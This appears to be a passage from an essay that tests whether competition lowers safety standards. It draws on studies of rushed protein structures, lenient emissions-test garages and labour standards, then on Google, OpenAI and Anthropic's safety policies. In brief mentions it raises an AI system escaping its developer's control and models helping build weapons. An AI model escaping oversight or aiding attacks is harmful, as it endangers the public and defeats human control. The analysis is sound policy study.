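The last row shows a trap like North and South's. If both scientists worked for 2.40 years, each would still finish first half the time and could expect about 60 per cent more reward. Real races in this field are milder. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, measured the penalty for finishing second. According to Kellogg Insight (2025), a business school's magazine, second-place projects are nearly 20 per cent less likely to appear in a top journal, and their papers receive 21 per cent fewer citations.

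A project's importance does not appear in the equation, because it multiplies the gains and the losses alike. Importance matters only because it attracts rivals. Scientists spend more to get into an important project, so each faces a higher *g* and hurries more. The model therefore predicts that scientists do their worst work on the most important proteins. This prediction could easily have been false, because people might instead take the most care over their most important work.

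### Twenty thousand proteins

The Protein Data Bank is a public archive of three-dimensional models of proteins. Leading journals have required scientists to deposit their models there since the late 1990s, so it contains nearly every solved structure, including the poor ones. Hill and Stein studied 20,434 structures deposited up to 2018, each the first of its kind.

To solve a structure, a scientist grows crystals of the protein, fires X-rays at them and fits a model to the pattern they make. Spending more time on the crystals or the model can improve the result. The quality index combines three scores, which measure how detailed the X-ray data are, how well the model fits data held back from the fitting, and how much of the protein's chain bends at implausible angles. The archive's software calculates or checks these scores, and in 2014 the archive ran it on all the older structures too.

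Hill and Stein also needed to know how important each protein looked before anyone had solved its structure. They predicted how many citations each structure would earn from facts a scientist would know at the start, such as the organism, the gene and the number of earlier papers on the protein. They call this prediction the project's potential. It explains only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, but it doesn't depend on how well the scientist then did the work. They counted a project as a race if a second team deposited the same structure before the archive released the first team's.

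They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of potential with structures at the 10th. The high-potential structures were about 4 percentage points more likely to be in a race, against a base rate of about 6 per cent. Scientists finished them two and a half months sooner, on projects that took nearly two years, and the structures were about 0.7 standard deviations lower in quality. If quality scores follow a bell curve, a drop of that size would move an average structure to about the 24th percentile. Lower quality can matter because designing a drug usually requires a precise structure. About 35 per cent of the structures from universities and industry fell short of a common quality threshold for drug design.

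Hill and Stein tested whether the quality gap arose because important proteins are harder to solve. Adjusting for the size of each protein, which predicts quality well, shrank the gap by only a tenth. They also compared projects led by the same scientist, in case careless scientists prefer famous problems. The high-potential projects still scored about half a standard deviation lower on quality. The difference in working time was no longer statistically significant in that comparison, so the evidence is firmer on quality than on speed.

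### Scientists with less reason to race

Some of the depositors had little interest in being first. Since the early 2000s, governments have funded structural-genomics groups to solve a wide variety of proteins and share the results. These groups published papers on only 19 per cent of their structures in the sample, compared with 83 per cent for other scientists. Hill and Stein use the structural-genomics groups as a comparison group to show how quality would vary with potential if competition mattered less. The table shows the change their estimates imply from a low-potential to a high-potential structure.

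| | Other scientists | Structural-genomics groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working time | 2.5 months less | 1.8 months more | 4.3 months |
| Quality, in standard deviations | 0.65 lower | 0.26 lower | 0.39 |

The two kinds of scientist did work of similar quality on proteins with low potential. The gap was wider for proteins with more potential, which is what we would expect if competition caused it. Hill and Stein attribute a fall in quality of about 0.4 standard deviations to competition, a little over half of the original figure.

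The right figure depends on why the publicly funded groups also did worse on important proteins. If these groups cared somewhat about priority, 0.4 is too low. If important proteins are harder in ways that size doesn't capture, 0.4 is about right, provided that the extra difficulty affects both groups equally. That assumption may not be true, because the publicly funded groups tended to choose smaller and less studied proteins than the other groups did.

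The comparison also shows that time can be a misleading measure of care. The publicly funded groups finished more than a year sooner on average, partly because they rarely waited to write a paper. Judging care by project length would therefore have ranked the two groups in the wrong order. Researchers comparing testing times at two AI companies could make the same mistake.

One of Hill and Stein's own tests found no clear effect. Projects that ended in a race differed in quality from those that didn't by only 0.02 standard deviations, with a margin of error of about 0.055. They blame the measure, because scientists respond to the threat of a race and many threatened races never happen. Simple arithmetic supports this explanation. Suppose half of all projects face a high threat and 10 per cent of those end in a race, while the other half face a low threat and 6 per cent end in a race. Suppose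 also that the high threat lowers the quality of scientists' work by 0.4 standard deviations. High-threat projects then make up 62.5 per cent of the races and 48.9 per cent of the rest, so the average difference in quality between the two groups is only about 0.05 standard deviations. A study of AI that looked for carelessness only where two companies released models in the same week could miss a large effect for the same reason.

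To avoid this problem, Hill and Stein compared human proteins with those of other organisms. Human proteins were 3.3 percentage points more likely to be the subject of a race, probably because they matter more to medicine, and the work on them was about 0.2 standard deviations lower in quality. This is evidence about competition only if human proteins don't differ in some other way that affects quality. They were no more complex than the others on the measures available.

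### What scientists say they would do

Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment, because competition in the archive was not randomly assigned. They asked structural biologists to imagine a project with promising early results. A random half read that the chance of another team working on something very similar was below 10 per cent, and the other half read that it was above 90 per cent.

The 309 scientists who answered expected to take 17 months without a likely rival and 11 months with one. Their score for planned checks, such as repeating key experiments and reviewing the analysis, was 3.4 per cent lower when they expected a rival. In a separate question, scientists put the chance of a rival at 72 per cent for a project fit for a top journal and at 57 per cent for a more modest one. This supports the first step of the model, in which important projects attract competition.

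The survey then went to scientists in other fields, from ecology to optics, and 8,237 people answered in all. Planned checks fell in ten of the eleven groups that Hill and Stein analysed, and the fall was statistically significant in nine. Fewer than one in ten of those invited replied, and people don't always do what they say they would. The answers are still useful because random assignment rules out harder proteins as an explanation for the fall.

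The structural biologists cut their planned time by about a third but cut their planned checks by much less. They may have expected to work longer hours or put other projects aside.

### What it cost to put right

Some rushed work is easy to improve. Hill and Stein give the example of Charles Sibley, who published a survey of egg proteins from more than 700 species of bird in 1960. If he had feared a rival and published half of it a year earlier, someone could have added the missing species without repeating his work. But improving a protein structure usually means solving it again from the beginning. Suppose a scientist could get a sharp structure in a year but publishes a blurred one after six months. A second scientist who wants the sharp version has to grow new crystals and spend the full year, so together they spend eighteen months on work the first could have done in twelve.

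Other scientists did much of this repeat work. When Hill and Stein replaced each first attempt with the best later version in the archive, about 75 per cent of the quality lost to racing came back. At 120,000 dollars for a typical structure, they put the cost since the archive opened in 1971 at between 2.3 and 6.6 billion dollars, or between 1.5 and 8.8 billion using other estimates of the price of a structure. The harm from the race was therefore mostly lost money and time, although some structures stayed blurred and drug designers had to wait for better versions of others.

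Hill and Stein's data show that competition lowered quality, which strongly supports the claim about the effect of competition. The support is weaker for the claim that competitors are in a trap, where they would all prefer a rule that slowed everyone down. Hill and Stein's model implies that the scientists would prefer such a rule, but the study didn't ask them.

### Governments that compete for trade

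The French statesman Jacques Necker described a race to the bottom between countries as early as 1788. If one country lets its employers treat workers badly, its goods become cheaper, and competing countries come under pressure to do the same. Working conditions worsened in many countries in recent decades as world trade grew, but a common trend doesn't show that the countries were responding to one another.

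Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi (2022), in *Has Global Trade Competition Really Led to a Race to the Bottom*, tested whether a country treats trade unions worse after its export competitors start to do so. They argue that earlier studies, which concluded that there was a race to the bottom, measured competition poorly. One sorted exports into ten broad categories, which put wood products together with steel. The studies also didn't separate years when rivals' standards fell from years when they rose, so countries that improved together would have looked like evidence of a race to the bottom.

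They used narrower product categories and gave more weight to large exporters, since Cambodia has more reason to watch China than the reverse. Their main analysis included only cases in which labour practices had worsened overall among a country's competitors. To separate the influence of competitors from trends that affect everyone, they relied on changes in competitors' labour practices that they could trace to how democratic each competitor was and to its government's ideology.

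A race to the bottom would produce a positive coefficient. In the first set of data, covering 137 countries from 1985 to 2002, the coefficient was 0.004 with a standard error of 0.025. In the second, covering 144 countries from 1994 to 2010, it was −0.025 with a standard error of 0.060. Neither is clearly different from zero. Among many alternative versions of the analysis, one showed a weak sign of a race, and it used the broad product categories that the researchers had criticised. They found no sign of regulatory chill, a milder problem in which countries put off improvements until their competitors improve.

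This null result counts against a popular version of the theory, but it covers only one kind of competition and one kind of standard. Governments may still lower standards to attract foreign factories, or let wages and workplace safety decline without restricting unions. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi suggest that domestic politics may matter more than rivals do, and that some countries may respond to cheap competitors by making better products and improving working conditions.

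The comparison also depends on what "more competition" means. Im and McLaren (2023), in *Global Value Chains and Labor Standards*, model how governments set labour standards. In their model, every country chooses stricter standards with trade than without it, because trade raises incomes and people with higher incomes want better conditions. But when more countries join an existing world economy, standards can get worse or better, depending on which countries compete with each other. A study that compares competition with no competition could therefore find that standards rise, even if a study of adding one competitor finds that they fall.

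### The California effect

Research on environmental rules has the same measurement problems, and the studies Nintil cites disagree. The best-known example of rising standards is California, which set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States. Carmakers wanted to sell there, so they built cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to oppose similar limits elsewhere, and some reason to welcome limits that their dirtier rivals would struggle to meet. Other states adopted California's rules, and German carmakers with large American sales favoured stricter rules in Europe.

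The political scientist David Vogel named this the California effect in *Trading Up* (1995), and contrasted it with the "Delaware effect" that critics of American company law describe. Both effects depend on competition, but for different things. A state that sells company charters attracts business by requiring less of companies, while a state with many rich car buyers can require more because a company that refuses loses those buyers.

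The effect is strongest when the rule applies to the product itself and making two versions costs more than making one. An inspector can test a car's exhaust at the border, but cannot tell from a shirt whether the factory that made it allowed a union. This may be one reason trade doesn't raise labour standards as easily. Some researchers have looked for a California effect in labour rights, in which importing countries pass their higher standards on to exporters. Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi allowed for this possibility in one version of their analysis and still found no race to the bottom.

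### Garages, rating agencies and airlines

New York State has private garages test cars' exhaust, and a garage that fails a car may lose the car owner's repair business, worth thousands of dollars over the years. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 of these garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed a larger share of cars and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

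Bennett and colleagues found several patterns that we wouldn't expect if areas with many garages simply had newer or cleaner cars. Extra garages led to more lenient tests only if they could take customers away from existing ones. Garages whose customers were unlikely to leave responded less. The effect was also larger for cars built before 1996, whose results are easiest to fake. A mechanic can test the exhaust of a clean car and record the result for a dirty one, but this is harder with later cars because they have a computer that records faults.

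New garages were especially lenient. They had few customers and a poor chance of surviving, and they couldn't compete on price because the price of a test was fixed. Each extra competitor, up to about the sixth, made garages more lenient, but by less each time. Competition also reduced the number of very strict garages, which fits Alexander's account of a multipolar trap.

Repeat business usually gives a company a reason to protect its reputation. Here it had the opposite effect, because the customers wanted a dishonest result and other people breathed the exhaust. Bond ratings have a similar problem, since the companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings. According to Bennett and colleagues, Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that ratings went up and gave investors less accurate information when a third rating agency entered the market.

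Bennett and colleagues also describe co-author Jason Snyder's study of American liver-transplant centres. Centres facing competition exaggerated how ill their patients were to move them up the waiting list, for example by putting them in intensive care unnecessarily. Because competing centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest.

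Carmakers have cheated on exhaust limits too. Volkswagen installed devices that detected laboratory tests and made its cars run more cleanly during them. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used more reliable data than laboratory tests provide. The researchers measured competition by a carmaker's market share and the number of similar models available to buyers, and found more cheating where competition was fierce. The California effect had raised the legal standard, but competition still weakened compliance where companies could cheat on the test.

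The evidence from airlines is less direct. Nancy Rose's 1990 study of 35 large American airlines between 1957 and 1986 found that less profitable airlines tended to have more accidents and other incidents, especially among smaller airlines. Competition can reduce profits, but so can expensive fuel or bad management, so the study is better evidence about the effect of low profits than about the effect of competition. The United States stopped controlling air fares and routes in 1978, which increased competition, and flying continued to become safer. As with Alder, the improvement doesn't show that competition had no effect. The government also kept its safety rules, so airlines could compete on price but weren't free to choose their own level of maintenance.

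Competition often improves the qualities that customers notice. Bennett and colleagues cite studies in which car dealers and supermarkets with more competitors kept more goods in stock. However, other studies of factories and retailers found the opposite.

### When competition lowers a standard

The table compares the clearest cases.

| Case | Can those who reward the competitor judge the standard? | Who bears most of the harm? | Does a common authority enforce it? | What competition did |
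|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein structures | Yes, but they also reward being first | Later researchers | The archive scores quality but sets no minimum | Lowered it |
| Car tests in New York | Yes, and they want leniency | The public | Yes, but garages can fake results | Lowered it |
| Bond ratings | Yes, and they want high ratings | Investors | No | Lowered it |
| Union rights | Rarely | Workers | No | No clear effect through exports |
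| California's exhaust limits | The state can | The public | Yes | Helped to raise it |
| Stock in supermarkets | Yes | Shoppers | Not needed | Raised it |

Competition can lower quality even when people can see it. Anyone can look up the quality of a protein structure, yet scientists still rushed, because journals and colleagues gave more credit to whoever came first. The outcome depends on whether the people who decide a competitor's success can see the standard and want it to be high. Supermarket shoppers want full shelves, but drivers and bond issuers could see how strict a garage or rating agency was and chose the lenient ones.

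When the people who choose don't bear the harm, someone else has to enforce the standard. A common regulator can do this by requiring companies to meet a high standard before they enter the market, as California did, but it has to be able to check the result. The garages and Volkswagen were both subject to a common rule and found ways to appear to meet it.

These conditions are only a pattern in a handful of cases, and researchers chose to study some of those cases because something had gone wrong. The New York study gives the best evidence for the pattern because it compares different customers and different tests within one industry. Labour rights are a reason not to rely on the pattern too much. Workers bear the harm, buyers rarely see it and there is no world regulator, so the pattern predicts a fall in labour rights, but Guasti and Koenig-Archibugi did not find one.

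### Which conditions hold for frontier AI

Customers notice when an AI system makes things up or leaks their data, so competition may well reduce these problems. The most serious risks from AI are more like car exhaust than empty shelves in two respects. Customers can't see how long the company looked for dangerous abilities before release, or how well it guards a model that only its own staff use. Outsiders would also bear much of the harm if someone used a model to attack a power grid or make a weapon.

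Repeat customers could push AI developers to be more safe or less safe. A bank that uses a model every day wants it to be secure, and may demand proof. But some customers want a model that refuses fewer requests, and a developer that relaxes its safeguards for them is like a garage that passes a polluting car in an emissions test.

Regulators have begun to cover all the large AI developers, but they mostly check whether each one follows a safety framework that it wrote itself. The new audit laws may also create a market like New York's market for vehicle emissions tests. If AI companies can choose and pay their auditors, the auditors will compete for customers who prefer a lenient report, and new audit firms with few clients may be the most willing to provide one. A regulator could reduce this risk by assigning auditors to companies or by repeating some of the audits itself.

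Some rules could produce a California effect. A developer that must test a model for dangerous abilities before selling it in one large market has also tested it for every other market. Safeguards that work as filters may not spread this way, because a company can switch them on in one market and off in another. Rules on sales also do little about models that a company uses only internally.

The reward for coming first may be much larger in AI than in structural biology, where the loser of a race still gets most of the credit. In the example with two scientists, reducing the loser's share from 80 per cent to nothing cut the time spent on the work from 1.75 years to 0.65. Hill and Stein's results may therefore understate how much AI developers hurry if they believe that the winner will take nearly everything, or overstate it if the second company to release a model can earn nearly as much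 as the first.

Some damage from AI would also be harder to repair. Later scientists could fix a poor protein structure because the archive showed its flaws, the first version did little damage in the meantime, and a new team could start again. The same is true of many faults in AI products. A company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can correct a bad answer or withdraw the model within hours. But it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded, and if the model has helped someone make a weapon, a safer version won't undo the harm. An error that let a system escape its developer's control might leave nobody able to start again. The 75 per cent that later scientists recovered is therefore a poor guide to how much of the damage from rushed AI development anyone could repair.

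## Have AI companies and governments lowered safeguards because of rivals?

### Google after ChatGPT

Google had a chatbot well before OpenAI launched ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It had announced LaMDA, the language model behind the chatbot, in 2021, but had let only a limited number of people try it. CNBC reported that employees asked at a company meeting in December 2022 whether Google had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, who led its AI research, answered that Google was moving more conservatively than a small start-up because wrong answers would damage its reputation more.

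According to the New York Times, Google's managers declared a "code red" that month over the threat to its search business. In January 2023 the newspaper described an internal presentation in which Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI, and to create a "green lane" that would speed up reviews of whether products were fair and ethical. Google announced its chatbot Bard in February and opened it to the public in March. Bloomberg reported in April that a manager responsible for these reviews had overruled members of her team who thought Bard wasn't ready. She replied that she had added risks to their list and passed it to senior managers, who approved a limited release as an experiment.

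This is good evidence for the race theory because Google already had the product, had given its reason for holding it back, and sped up just after a rival's launch, and documents from the time link the two. However, Google may also have learned from the launch that wrong answers would probably hurt its reputation less than Dean had feared, since millions of people used ChatGPT and forgave its mistakes. A company without rivals could have learned the same thing from a university's chatbot. That lesson would justify fewer checks for false answers but not faster ethics reviews, so the race theory explains the green lane somewhat better than the lesson does.

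Google may also have held LaMDA back for commercial reasons, since a chatbot that answers questions directly could take traffic from its search advertisements. If so, competition ended a delay that had little to do with safety. Nobody seems to have published how long the reviews took before and after the green lane opened, so it's hard to say how much less careful Google became.

### OpenAI's testing times

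The Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the tests, reported in April 2025 that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models, down from months. OpenAI had tested GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023, but some people testing its model o3 had less than a week. One person who had tested GPT-4 said testers found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. People familiar with the matter blamed competitive pressure for the shorter tests.

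This report is much better evidence than the untraceable claim that testing time fell by 40 to 80 per cent, because it names a company and its models and relies on people who knew the tests. But those people were anonymous, and people who talk to journalists about safety testing are probably less happy with it than their colleagues are.

OpenAI told the newspaper that it had made its tests more efficient, partly by automating them. A few days later, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), which announced OpenAI's new safety rules, gave a related reason. It said the company could now improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs", and needed automated tests that could keep up. The Decoder, a technology news site, connected the announcement with the reports of shorter reviews.

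When a company releases models more often, testing time per model can fall much more than total testing time. Suppose a company used to release one model a year after 26 weeks of tests, and now releases six a year after four weeks of tests each. Testing time per model has fallen by 85 per cent, but the company still tests for 24 weeks a year. If each model differs only slightly from the last, the shorter tests may do little harm. But all six rounds would miss a danger that takes two months to find. The company may also be releasing models more often because its rivals are, so this explanation doesn't rule out the claim that competition lowers safeguards.

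Automation should mainly shorten tests that a computer can run. If it fully explained OpenAI's shorter testing, experts looking for dangers by hand would have kept most of their time. Outside groups also reportedly had only days, and OpenAI's automated tests would not have sped up their work much. This is some evidence for the race theory, but the tests' planned and actual end dates would be much better evidence.

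A later dispute about OpenAI's safety staff is harder to interpret. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI said the team remained. Even if the newspaper was right, the same people might have continued the same work in other teams. OpenAI could also have had a financial reason to reorganise, since investors would want a return even if it had no rivals. OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) describes pressure on them to justify enormous valuations with better and better models.

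### OpenAI's clause about rivals

In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk of severe harm. For a model at the "Critical" level, it must also sufficiently reduce that risk during development. In April 2025, OpenAI announced that it "may adjust" its requirements if "another frontier AI developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards".

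OpenAI set four conditions for using this exception. It would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, check that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards "at a level more protective" (presumably than the rival's). Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the exception.

OpenAI could have adopted this clause even if it didn't care about losing customers. Suppose the chance of a major AI-assisted attack in a given year is 1 per cent when every company guards its models, and rises to 3 per cent when a rival releases an unguarded one. If OpenAI then removes its own safeguards, the chance may rise only to 3.2 per cent, because most attackers already have what they need. OpenAI's safeguards used to prevent a rise of 2 percentage points and now prevent a rise of 0.2, so a company that cared only about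 public safety might decide to put the effort elsewhere.

This reasoning applies to misuse, because attackers can choose the least guarded model, but not to the danger that a model will escape its developer's control, because a rival's uncontrolled model doesn't make OpenAI's safer. If OpenAI ever relaxed its safeguards against loss of control because of a rival, competition would explain the decision much better than the reasoning about attackers would.

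The clause could still lead to a race to the bottom. Suppose OpenAI and another company have both adopted it, and both have safeguards at level 8 out of 10. A newcomer then releases a dangerous model with safeguards at level 3. The two companies may drop to level 4 if they judge that the other conditions hold, but no lower, because they have promised to stay above the newcomer. So the least careful developer, which may have no safety policy, determines how far the others can lower their safeguards.

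Other developers have made similar reservations. In the February 2025 version of its safety framework, Google DeepMind wrote that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It argued that some measures do little for society unless every developer applies them. Anthropic had also reserved the right to weaken key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones.

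OpenAI's clause seems to have remained in force through 2026. OpenAI wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks, and its *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, applies the framework to a new model. Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that the company was rewriting the framework, but OpenAI does not appear to have published the new text by the end of November.

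### Why a written condition is better evidence than a cut

If North cuts its testing from eight weeks to three, outsiders see the cut but not what North would have done without South. Suppose instead that North has written in its policy that it will test for eight weeks, or for three if South releases an untested model. North has then said what it would do in both cases, including the one that never occurs, which is the counterfactual a study of competition needs.

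A policy like this also makes some other explanations for a cut less likely. Managers who think the last five weeks of tests are useless have no reason to keep them until South acts. North also wrote the condition in advance, so nobody can accuse a researcher of inventing it to explain the cut.

But companies may never use the clauses that let them relax safeguards, and may break their promises to keep them. OpenAI promised to announce any adjustment publicly and doesn't appear to have announced one, so it has either not used its clause or broken that promise. It is known to have added safeguards in 2026. Constantin says its new monitoring takes about 20 per cent extra computing power, and OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes safety requirements that slow its releases.

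A condition on rivals' conduct can even help prevent a race. OpenAI's clause could work like North's threat in the repeated game, if rivals care whether OpenAI relaxes its rules. Askell and colleagues list five factors that help companies cooperate. One is limited exposure, which means a company doesn't lose much if it is careful and the others aren't. A company that can relax its rules when a rival cheats has less exposure, so it may be willing to promise more.

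### Anthropic and the significant lead

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, matched dangerous capabilities with safeguards the company had to have in place. PC Gamer quotes the original commitment to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if Anthropic's safety procedures could not keep up. Anthropic could always revise the policy, but until it did, the duty to pause applied regardless of which AI company was ahead.

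In February 2026, Anthropic replaced that duty with conditional promises. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) applies them to "highly capable" models, which could compress two years of AI progress into one. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it promises to delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. That promise lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".

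The table shows what Anthropic promises in each situation. The last row follows from the others.

| What Anthropic knows about its competitors | What it promises |
|---|---|
| There is clear evidence that none will soon have a highly capable model | To delay until it can make a strong safety case, as long as it keeps a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that all those close to such a model can make a strong safety case | To match or exceed their overall safety, and to delay until it does |
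| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| A competitor is close and may be careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic's promise to delay, in the second row, becomes less likely to apply as more competitors get close. If there is an 80 per cent chance of strong evidence that any one competitor is careful, and the competitors are independent, the chance of having such evidence for all of four competitors is only 41 per cent. Anthropic also makes no promise to delay when it can't tell what its competitors are doing, which is usually the case. By contrast, OpenAI's clause keeps its ordinary requirements in place until a rival releases something dangerous.

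Anthropic gave competition as a reason for the change. It described a collective action problem in which a developer that paused alone would fall behind and "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It said this situation "has not yet arisen" but looked likely enough to prepare for. Anthropic therefore changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do. Such an expectation is enough to start a race to the bottom if other developers respond in the same way.

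Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that have less to do with competition. It said that its tests often could not establish whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had become more interested in economic growth than in safety, and that some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for any company to achieve alone. For the last of these, it cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which describes security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible". GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* discusses another problem with the old rules, which gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

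Each of these reasons could justify rewriting the policy, but none fully explains why a duty to delay should end when Anthropic loses its lead. If unclear tests were the whole problem, Anthropic could have defined the thresholds better and kept an unconditional pause. If some safeguards are impossible today, a company without rivals could wait for someone to invent them. It would lose revenue, but nobody would overtake it. The condition about the lead makes most sense if Anthropic cares what happens when a competitor gets ahead.

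Anthropic says that if it fell behind, less careful developers would set the pace and it would lose its ability to do safety research. That motive is public-spirited, but it still fits the race theory. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a company that distrusts its rivals' safety work has high enmity, whatever its reasons, and takes more risks to stay ahead. The clause also resembles the model's prediction that a developer with a larger lead is more careful.

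The case is weaker evidence of what Anthropic did. In the same document, the company promised to maintain or improve its existing protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals did. The conditional promises cover more dangerous models, so Anthropic could weaken those promises without removing any safeguards from models already on sale.

Anthropic kept the condition about its lead in later versions. In April 2026 it added what it called a clarification, that the listed promises do not prevent it from pausing in other circumstances. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force from 8 July, the company "would strongly consider pausing" in cases the promises don't cover, but it is not obliged to. Anthropic also redefined a highly capable model as one that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or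 one that comes with a doubling in the pace of AI progress because of automated research.

The policy may change again. *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the company plans new rules on the speed of research. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also paused the general release of new advanced models in November 2026. Someone predicting the company's conduct from its minimum promises might not have expected this.

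In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive calls a race to the bottom driven by commercial competition "very real", but argues that a race to the top can counteract it (Amodei, 2026). He says that Anthropic has given up revenue and parts of its lead to stay true to its mission. He knows the decisions, but he also has an interest in making these claims. The world would have less need of a company founded to counteract a race to the bottom if there were no such race.

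### When the customer wants fewer restrictions

In early 2026, the US Defense Department stopped using Anthropic's Claude after the company refused to allow its use for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The department also labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Hours later, OpenAI announced a deal to provide models for the department's classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Critics said the deal allowed broad military use, while OpenAI said it shared many of Anthropic's concerns.

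This case is closer to Alexander's multipolar trap than to the race to the bottom between North and South, because Anthropic kept its restrictions and lost a customer as a result. The customer wanted fewer restrictions, like the New York drivers who preferred lenient garages. But to tell whether competition affected OpenAI's terms, we would need to know what it would have agreed to without Anthropic as a competitor. It might have accepted the same terms. Refusing also brought Anthropic some business, as Claude rose to the top of Apple's download charts in the following days.

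Max Tegmark, who founded the Future of Life Institute, rejects the idea that companies are helpless in such situations. He told Axios that they had stalled broad regulation for years, and that "it's their fault that we have the race condition in the first place". If he is right, they failed to support the kind of rule that could have freed them from competitive pressure to lower safeguards. Anthropic writes in its policy that outside bodies should govern all the leading developers. But a company risks little by saying this in public, so records of what it asked lawmakers for in private would be better evidence.

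### Governments and competitiveness

The European Union postponed its AI Act's rules for high-risk systems in July 2026. It moved the starting date from August 2026 to December 2027 for most of these systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The European Commission had argued that simpler rules would make European companies more competitive. It also said that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late.

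Late standards would be a good reason for delay even if no other country were developing AI. The EU also loosened only some of its rules. It has been able to enforce its rules for the most capable general-purpose models since August 2026, and the law that delayed the high-risk duties also added bans on AI-generated intimate images and child sexual abuse material, according to the National Law Review. If competition over powerful AI had been the main reason, the EU would more likely have loosened the rules for the most capable models.

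American leaders name a rival more directly. In a New York Times interview in May 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he didn't know whether the United States could pause AI development, partly because China might not pause too. Mills reports that in September 2026 Donald Trump wrote "Whoever wins AI, WINS!" and repeated that he would not slow AI down.

A government that refuses to slow AI development is not lowering an existing safeguard. At most, this is regulatory chill, where competition keeps a government from adopting a new rule. To show that, we would need reason to think that the United States would have adopted a stricter rule if China were far behind. That is doubtful, since Congress went decades without passing a general privacy law, and fear of China was not the main obstacle. Politicians who dislike regulation, or whose supporters do, have a reason to mention China even if it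 doesn't affect their decision.

Amodei's essay shows how a stated reason can be sincere without making much difference to his position. He opposes stopping AI development because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. But he also says that AI will bring great benefits and that companies can build it safely, so he would probably oppose a halt even if no authoritarian state had an AI industry.

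If China offered an enforceable agreement to slow both countries equally, the response would help show whether fear of China is what prevents American leaders from slowing down. If it is, the offer should change their minds. If they still refused, their objection would have to be something else. The two governments agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, but this doesn't test the claim because it doesn't require either country to slow down.

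### Ranking the cases

The table ranks the cases by how much each multiplies the odds of the race theory relative to the best alternative explanation. The probabilities are judgements, and a reasonable person could double or halve some of the ratios.

| Evidence | Best alternative | If the race theory is true | If the alternative is true | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic makes its duty to delay depend on its lead | Unclear thresholds and impossible safeguards | 0.30 | 0.06 | 5 |
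| Google speeds up reviews within weeks of ChatGPT's launch | Google learned that users forgive mistakes | 0.60 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Insiders say OpenAI cut tests from months to days, and blame competition | Automation and smaller, more frequent releases | 0.60 | 0.30 | 2 |
| OpenAI reserves the right to adjust safeguards after a rival's release | Safeguards achieve less once a rival has none | 0.45 | 0.30 | 1.5 |
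| American leaders refuse to slow down and mention China | They oppose regulation anyway | 0.90 | 0.75 | 1.2 |
| The EU postpones its high-risk rules | The technical standards were late | 0.50 | 0.45 | 1.1 |

Anthropic's clause ranks first because the alternative explanations don't account for its most distinctive condition. But the clause is evidence about a promise. Google's green lane and OpenAI's shorter tests are evidence about what companies did, so they deserve more weight than the ranking suggests when the question is whether competition has already reduced safety effort.

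Multiplying the ratios would exaggerate the evidence, because the cases aren't independent. They are also well known because a rival seemed to matter. Suppose developers had made eight major revisions to their safety policies, each with a 30 per cent chance of containing a condition like Anthropic's under the race theory and a 6 per cent chance under the alternative. The chance of at least one such condition would be 94 per cent under the race theory and 39 per cent under the alternative. If someone searched all eight revisions and reported only the most striking one, the ratio would be about 2.4 instead of 5.

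## Does restraint by competing AI companies count against the theory?

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic slowed work on new models several times, although no law or agreement required it. The simplest form of the race theory rules this out. A September column in the Financial Express argued that every company may prefer a more cautious industry, but "no company wants to be the only one to do so". If that means no company will slow down alone, OpenAI had already disproved it by doing so in August. If it means only that no company will slow down enough to lose its place, the claim fits everything that happened that year, and perhaps anything else that could have happened.

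### What the companies held back

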